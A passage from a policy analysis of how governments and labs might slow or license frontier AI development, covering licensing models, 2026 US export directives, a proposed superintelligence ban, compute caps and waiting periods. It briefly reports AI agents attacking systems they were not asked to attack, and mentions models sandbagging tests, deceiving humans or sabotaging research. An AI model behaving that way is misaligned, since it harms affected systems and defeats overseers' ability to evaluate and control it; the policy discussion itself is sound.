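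The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, also sets no limit on speed. It calls for internal controls and outside audits at those companies. Gan concludes that it could lower risk through more safety work without slowing the race.

A required share of safety compute also gives labs a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, so a regulator has to check what the chips are doing and not just what the company calls it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, points out that even genuine safety research can advance capability. If a limit on releases stops a lab from selling its newest model, the lab can still use it for its own research, where rivals and regulators see less of it. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this would make mutual restraint harder.

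Limits on resources can also reduce safety. Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few enough firms they also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. In such a market, a cap on compute would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

A regulator may also want labs to substitute one kind of competition for another. If a law stops labs from training models on data about dangerous pathogens, they may compete on coding or customer service instead. A pause on capability research frees chips that can serve customers, so labs might compete on price for a while. Before adopting a restriction, a regulator should therefore ask how labs would compete instead, and whether that would be safer.

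### Do compliance costs protect large firms?

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that equals 0.2% of the computing budget of a lab that spends $10 billion on computing, but half the computing budget of a lab that spends $40 million. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

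In race models, driving out competitors may be an advantage, since fewer competitors usually means less risk. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But a cost of $20 million would hardly drive out any of the handful of companies at the frontier. It would drive out smaller companies that weren't leading the race, so customers would have fewer choices and the leaders would keep racing as before.

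Exempting small developers avoids much of this harm, as long as the exemption depends on something that tracks danger. If it depended only on headcount, developers could move restricted work to a firm with few employees and a very capable model. By contrast, a merger of two frontier labs does remove a competitor, but it also concentrates economic and possibly political power.

### Can rivalry reward safety?

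Competition can delay the release of an AI product as well as hasten it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a product now or test it first. If the first to market gains an advantage, both can release too early, especially if their technologies are so similar that they are likely to be safe or unsafe together. But if laboratory tests reveal little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. Both can then wait longer than would be best for their joint profits.

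In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that rivalry can spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and its reputation attracts staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

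In the two-lab game, this is a reward for being careful. If better recruits and more loyal customers were worth more than 22 to a careful lab, both labs would be careful without any penalty. Such a reward is plausible for safety that customers notice, like a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. It is less plausible for protection against a pandemic, because most of the victims would not be the lab's customers.

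Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wants legislation to set speed limits, which suggests that he doesn't expect example alone to control the pace. His evidence about recruitment is his own account, and he heads a company that benefits from the argument. Interest in a practice also doesn't guarantee its adoption.

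Better evidence would come from practices that delay a lab's work or reduce its revenue. The argument would be much stronger if rivals adopted such a practice soon after losing staff or customers to the lab that started it, and before any government asked them to. It would be stronger still if they kept the practice after one of them dropped it. The spread of outside evaluation in 2026 is a weak test. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, but the White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry, so it is hard to say how much of the spread was due to rivalry. A delayed release would be a stronger test. If one lab held back a finished model for safety reasons, its competitors could either use the time to test their own models or launch them sooner.

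## Can governments forbid AI research or require permission for it?

A law can bind every developer in a country at once, so no lab has to slow down first and hope that its rivals follow. Legislatures can pass such laws, as they already forbid companies to build a nuclear reactor without a licence or sell a new drug without testing it. For AI research, the harder problems are defining the forbidden work so that developers can recognise it beforehand, and identifying evidence that inspectors can check. Inspectors can fairly easily find a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips, but not an experiment that uses eight.

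### Permission before training, use or release

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American agencies that could serve as models for approval regulation of AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The agencies differ most in how early a company has to ask for permission.

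| | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs (FDA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must ask | Before putting a new design into service, and before manufacturing copies | Before trials on people, and again before sale | Before construction, and again before operation |
| Evidence | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests | Laboratory and animal studies, then clinical trials | Safety analysis of the site and design, accident prevention |
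| After approval | Inspections; the agency can ground a fleet | Safety monitoring; the agency can withdraw approval | Inspections; the agency can order a shutdown |
| Nearest AI equivalent | Tests before release | Permission at each stage of testing | Permission before a large training run |

AI rules modelled on aviation regulation would let a lab train and study a model freely. Rules modelled on nuclear regulation would cover the training run itself, but the regulator would have to judge the model before it exists, based on plans, security arrangements and the behaviour of smaller models.

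In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei favours regulating AI like aviation for now. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. This would work least well against automated research, because a company can use a model for that without releasing it. Amodei thinks stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials, may become necessary.

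Every application for permission goes through the same steps, starting with a trigger that determines whether a developer needs permission. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends training compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also spares universities and small firms from having to apply. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped.

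A fixed threshold also weakens over time. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms have an effect equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. After three years at that rate, a developer could stay under the threshold while training a model that would originally have needed 16 times as much compute. The article therefore treats a threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely, and recommends that regulators be able to update it. Regulators also have to decide which compute counts. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, and a rule that did the same would encourage developers to move work into post-training.

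Next, the developer submits evidence, usually as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the model is safe enough. The tests may miss an ability nobody thought to look for. The regulator then approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as a limited list of customers. Speed matters more here than in medicine, where Amodei estimates that getting through the regulatory pipeline typically takes seven to eight years, because a model would be worthless after that long.

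A developer that is refused permission must be able to appeal to a court, and Mark and Scher would make the government justify its refusal. They consider clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to the courts necessary in case judges treat AI models as protected speech. The penalty for going ahead without permission must be larger than what the developer could gain.

### Laws that require disclosure

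None of the main frontier AI laws now on the books requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027. Both are transparency laws, and Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315 as another.

SB 53 can stop work in one indirect way. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so a company that promises to halt training at some level of danger can face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the company writes the framework itself, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing and supporting infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

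The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model taken off the European market. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it can make dangerous research less profitable but can't forbid it.

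The American state laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI rules, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step under the order. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws. In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

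### Licensing in practice, June to October 2026

Throughout 2026, the federal government denied wanting to license AI models, but it came close to doing so. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House then drafted an order on frontier models. The draft gave the government access to new models for 90 days before their release. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, one objection was that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement.

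Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, with the 90 days cut to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the director of the National Security Agency to set a classified threshold of hacking ability. A developer whose model exceeds it may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. It also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

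On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the ban covered its own foreign employees and that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considered this unavoidable in practice, since a company could hardly sort the users of a mass-market product by nationality overnight.

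Accounts of the motive differ. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials feared a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could let outsiders use Fable's hacking skills. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another claim, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

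On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Four days later, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that its models no longer needed an export licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access to Anthropic's models began to return on July 1. A week later, the administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

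By early August, officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but they declined to publish it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) repeated the description and pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. The Foundation for American Innovation, which isn't one of the administration's opponents on the left, had reached the same judgement in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

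The system lacks most of what approval regulation needs. The trigger is secret, nobody has published a standard of evidence, and the order creates no right of appeal. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company was a "supply chain risk", so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting out of caution or to punish the company. Conner warns that a president could use the same discretion to favour one company over its competitors. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that leading developers may welcome this arrangement, because they help design the rules and can become trusted partners while smaller firms are left out.

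Still, the directive took a frontier model off the market within hours, which no disclosure law could have done. It didn't forbid training. Its ban on access by foreign employees came closest to restricting research, since some of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much more ambitious bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had safety rules and a review process in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before deploying it. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.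 Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill to ban AI "superintelligence" proposed by Casar and Sanders had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies supported it, but *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

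The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cause trouble even in a friendlier Congress. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

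The word "matches" widens the ban to cover AGI as well as AI that surpasses humans. A prosecutor might argue that it covers models already on sale, which Amodei says write most of the code at major AI companies. The disempowerment test has the opposite problem, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model passes it.

Timing makes both tests harder to apply. A developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, when the developer may already have committed the crime. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A workable ban would probably have to regulate things developers know in advance, such as compute, or require them to stop when a specified test gives a specified result.

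The bill moves in that direction by listing "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. But some models may already help with biological weapons, and a chatbot can deceive someone. Officials would ban much of today's industry if they read the list broadly, but the warning may come too late if they read it narrowly. The department would have to settle this through detailed rules, and the pause would last until it had written them.

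### Authority, speed and fair procedure

An American agency can't start requiring approval for AI research on its own initiative. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject a plan that pushed power companies from coal toward other energy sources. Congress had let the EPA regulate emissions from power plants, but hadn't clearly let it restructure the energy market. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

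Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They found no agency with authority over frontier models in general, though the FAA can regulate AI in aircraft and the FDA can regulate it in medical devices. President Biden based part of a 2023 order on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in an emergency, but Mark and Scher think it is a poor basis for restricting anything. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise concludes that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

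This helps explain why the administration turned to export controls, which rest on existing law. But those controls cover transfers to foreigners, so an agency can do little with them to restrict what American staff train on American chips. A permanent licensing requirement for training needs a new statute.

Even with a statute, rulemaking is slow. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take up to another 90 days to review the final rule. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it halves in those 240 days. A standard form for collecting test results from companies needs separate clearance, which Mark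 and Scher list as 208 days of steps followed by a final review of up to 60 days.

Agencies can skip public comment for rules on military or foreign affairs, or for "good cause" in an emergency, but courts sometimes reject these claims. Courts let aviation authorities skip comment on a 2003 rule that barred people considered security risks from holding pilots' licences. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, a judge blocked the federal mask mandate for travellers, partly because officials had misused the "good cause" exception. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI approvals from both public comment and White House review.

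The June 2026 directive was fast partly because nobody had to publish criteria, gather evidence or hear the company first. This is a reason to keep such directives subject to other requirements. Conner suggests a compromise in which Congress gives the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes someone's property or liberty, also limits how the government can take away a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. An AI company might claim the same protection for a licence it already holds. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it can when it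 seizes diseased food.

A company has a much weaker claim to a licence it has never had than to one it already holds. Courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist, though money already spent on preparation could support a lawsuit. Refusing permission before training is therefore legally safer than withdrawing it from a finished product. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licences expire unless the developer renews them.

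### Does a cap on compute stop research?

Congress could avoid some of the arguments about definitions by capping compute. This would directly limit the size of new models, but developers could still look for algorithms that get more out of the permitted amount. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigated how much a cap would hinder that search.

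Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list includes the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and better ways to prepare text and divide work among chips. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how much total computation the experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

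A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher may perform in a given period. A hardware cap limits how many operations per second a researcher's chips can perform, and so how many chips the researcher may own or use. The difference matters for work such as ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips. ZeRO's experiments needed so few operations that they would pass almost any FLOP cap, but they used hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used a single machine with eight much older chips.

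Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under each cap. Limiting researchers to either the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Both limits are very strict, yet the transformer would have fitted well within the eight-H100 cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

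The count has some weaknesses. It gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so blocking half of the improvements could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which makes the caps look too weak, but it also doesn't account for researchers adapting, which makes them look too strong. The largest gap may be that Barnett studied only pre-training in open models, which leaves out post-training and whatever methods the leading labs keep secret.

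Caps might also hinder research more in the future. Among improvements whose experiments needed significant computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, experiments for a typical improvement would need 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts to train frontier models in 2025, so a cap aimed only at the largest training runs would still not affect most of this research.

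A training cap can still delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the cap limits developers to a tenth of the compute they would otherwise use. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, developers make up the difference in about two years. To delay that capability for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the law.

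### What a ban on algorithmic research would take

To stop developers from catching up in this way, a government would also have to define and forbid some research into algorithms. FlashAttention, one of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue, produces the same mathematical result as an older method but uses the chip's memory more efficiently. It would be hard to ban such work without also banning ordinary software engineering, but allowing it would permit much of what makes models cheaper to train. Safety researchers would need an exemption because they train models with the same methods, and labs would again be tempted to relabel their work to qualify.

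Enforcement would have to cover even a single server. Barnett mentions a central registry of AI chips, devices that verify a chip's location and meters that count its operations. With these, officials could tell that someone was running experiments, but not necessarily for what purpose. They would also need access to code and laboratory records, and would probably need to protect employees who reported violations. Nuclear regulators have an easier task, because a bomb requires materials that few people can obtain.

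The closest American precedent for controlling research results is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory, without an official having to classify it. Mark and Scher consider a similar scheme for AI, which would need a new act of Congress and would face strong free-speech objections. Leaked information could also spread online before the government could stop it. In 2023, classified American assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms before the FBI arrested the man who had leaked them. Secrecy only limits who learns of a discovery, so the government would need a separate prohibition on the experiments themselves.

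A narrower law could cover only the frontier developers. They run the most expensive experiments, and a regulator could inspect their buildings and prosecute their executives. It could also require a licence for each major research programme and audit how each developer used its chips. This could slow the frontier developers, but small groups could keep finding cheaper ways to reach capabilities that those developers already had.

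## How would a speed limit on frontier AI development work?

A speed limit would let companies keep developing stronger AI models, but more slowly. Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress directly, so each proposal limits something related to it, such as research compute or the age of the models that help with research. That choice determines what inspectors would have to check and how companies could cheat.

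### From a pause letter to draft legislation

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more capable models, but developers carried on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

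Employees of frontier companies revived the idea in July 2026. In a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had over 1,300 signers in early August, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found mixed evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had put progress on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration.

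Amodei's essay followed on September 12. Two developments had convinced him: AI models were speeding up the creation of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack. He called for outside evaluators inside companies, limits on pace agreed among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some coordination between companies would face legal obstacles. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax.

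*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes five principles for a federal law that Amodei proposed on November 30. The fifth would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes this limit as a set of thresholds that a company couldn't cross without matching gains in safety and security. Under the other four principles, frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait before using each significantly stronger model to help build its successor.

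Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### What a speed limit could restrict

| Rule | What it limits | What an inspector must see | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All training of stronger models | That every chip serves outside customers | Generating training data before the pause |
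| Compute floors | The share of compute left for capability research | What each group of chips is doing | Buying back data that a customer made with the company's model |
| Cap on research compute | Total research computation in a year | Complete usage records, including failed experiments | Labelling research as inference, or splitting the company |
| Waiting period | The age of the models that help with AI research | When each model finished training and what it has worked on since | Describing capability research as safety research |
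| Conditional threshold | Specified kinds of automated research, once they become dangerous | How much research AI does and how often people review it | Making models do badly on tests |
| Risk ceiling | The estimated chance of catastrophe each month | Models, training plans, safeguards and incidents | Pressing assessors for lower estimates |

The simplest of these rules is a pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing one by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models with less compute, which would leave more for training once the pause ended. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

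Compute floors would allow some training. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

This would reduce the speed of research by a smaller proportion than its compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so cutting research from 50% of a company's compute to 5% would leave about a third of the original speed. If the company's total compute kept doubling every six months, 5% of it would equal the original 50% after about 20 months. The regulator would have to keep raising the floors to prevent research from speeding up again.

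A cap on research compute would limit the total amount instead of the share. felipecalerof proposes an annual cap for each company, with a tax on research compute that rises as the company approaches the cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous model. Companies with approved safety cases could get larger allowances, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety. But if the caps affected only the leading companies, the others would catch up, and more companies would soon have equally dangerous models.

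### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Companies already use AI models for mundane research tasks, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone can use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

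The AI Futures Project suggests a longer gap, under which AI researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still sell its newest model, so the public would probably have it before the company's own researchers could use it. The gap would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals to its successor. It would slow research most if new models were much better researchers than old ones, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast would have less reason to object.

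However, a nine-month gap would delay progress by less than nine months, because researchers would keep working with older models. In Gan's numerical scenario, even a 21-month gap delays development by at most a year.

If a speed limit covers only "significantly" stronger models, a company might improve its models in steps too small to count. And if the limit allows researchers to use a new model for product work but not for AI research, an inspector has to tell the two apart when the model is writing software for both.

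### What companies have done without a law

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research into stronger ones, though its safety and security teams can use it. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors.

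In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If humanity is six generations of models away from losing control, and nothing advances during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by only 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, since researchers would still make progress with older models. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do.

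The company is probably giving up more through its other steps. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff into safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capability research.

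Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay is a real sacrifice, it could test his "Race to the Top", though rivals have had only a few days to respond. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's progress the day before his announcement.

OpenAI's Altman has endorsed pacing, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company also wants to pace. But endorsing pacing in principle doesn't commit a company to postpone a training run or keep a new model out of research for a fixed time. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to slow down could put the public at risk.

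### Limits that depend on danger

A fixed limit on compute or waiting time may be too strict while models are fairly safe and too loose once they become dangerous. Fist and colleagues therefore propose conditional thresholds. The government would first specify which kinds and levels of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, protection for society or new uses of existing models.

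This might appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects automation to have little effect can accept a threshold they think no company will reach. Fist and colleagues also expect that, under this kind of pacing, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. However, they leave the thresholds to later analysis, and the government doesn't yet collect the necessary evidence. Companies would have to disclose, for example, how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI, how often people review those experiments, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

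The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would directly limit the risk that a company's operations pose. Several outside groups would estimate that risk for a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates. The government might, for example, forbid a company to run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company could comply by slowing down, but also by taking precautions that limits on compute don't reward, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaved or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read.

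A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe is still enormous. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project bases the 1% limit on an assumed 75% risk at full speed, which it thinks the United States could reduce to around 40% without losing its lead over China. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed limit for one AI company, spread evenly over a month, would be roughly 14,000 times higher per hour.

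### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

A regulator might want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall so far behind that a rival country takes the lead. Gan studies whether a regulator can make both promises when nobody knows how much protection safety research provides.

His model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. A lab's compute, K, doubles every six months. The lab gives a share x to capability research and a share s to safety research, and uses the rest for customers. In the numerical scenario, capability F, safety knowledge S and monthly hazard λ follow these equations:

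dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of capability research. The factor φ(F) also rises tenfold over the course of development, because stronger models are better researchers. Safety knowledge grows at the rate σ when the lab devotes its usual 5% of compute to safety. The multiplier y(s) rises with that share, but with diminishing returns, so devoting all the lab's compute to safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast.

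In the hazard equation, h(F) is the state hazard of having a model, and k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

The scenario caps total hazard at 0.0492 a month across three companies, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create 57 times that hazard. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times to reach the cap. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 for full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can both stay under the cap and finish within 30 months.

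Gan's solution is for the lab to spend up to a year using all its compute for safety research, without advancing capabilities. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can then follow its original 18-month development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the remaining 87.5% into safety research.

The table compares this policy with two cheaper versions. The risks are for a productivity of 1, which means that safety research works as well as the scenario assumes.

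| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling at productivity 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of compute into safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put 5% of compute into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

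The most cautious policy leaves an 8% risk if productivity is only 0.69, far below the 75% at full speed. But customers get no service for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because services become much more valuable later, when the models are better and the lab has far more compute.

That also makes the policy hard to finance. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate under every policy, but a lab without paying customers might not be able to buy more chips. If its compute grew more slowly, the replay would take a larger share of it and leave less for safety.

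The numbers are judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project, which put its proposals together in about a week, supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of permitted delay, and the 40% risk that Gan used to set the productivity of safety research. Gan assumed that the group's system of risk assessments would work like a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has observed such an effect. He also notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%, though a lower starting risk wouldn't change the productivity needed if the ceiling fell in proportion.

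Learning first also works well only if early discoveries protect later models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests they may not, at least when later models are much stronger. Suppose half of safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, while stronger models eventually make safety research three times as productive. The best time to start a single 12-month safety pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. But waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

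If safety research is less productive than assumed, compute floors still produce the planned delay but leave more danger, while a risk ceiling keeps the danger down by extending the delay. In the scenario, floors would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models. Under a ceiling, the delay would grow to 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government worried about a foreign rival would probably abandon the ceiling before then.

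### Inspectors inside the companies

Inspectors can't enforce most of these limits using only public information. Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, to have ongoing access like an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

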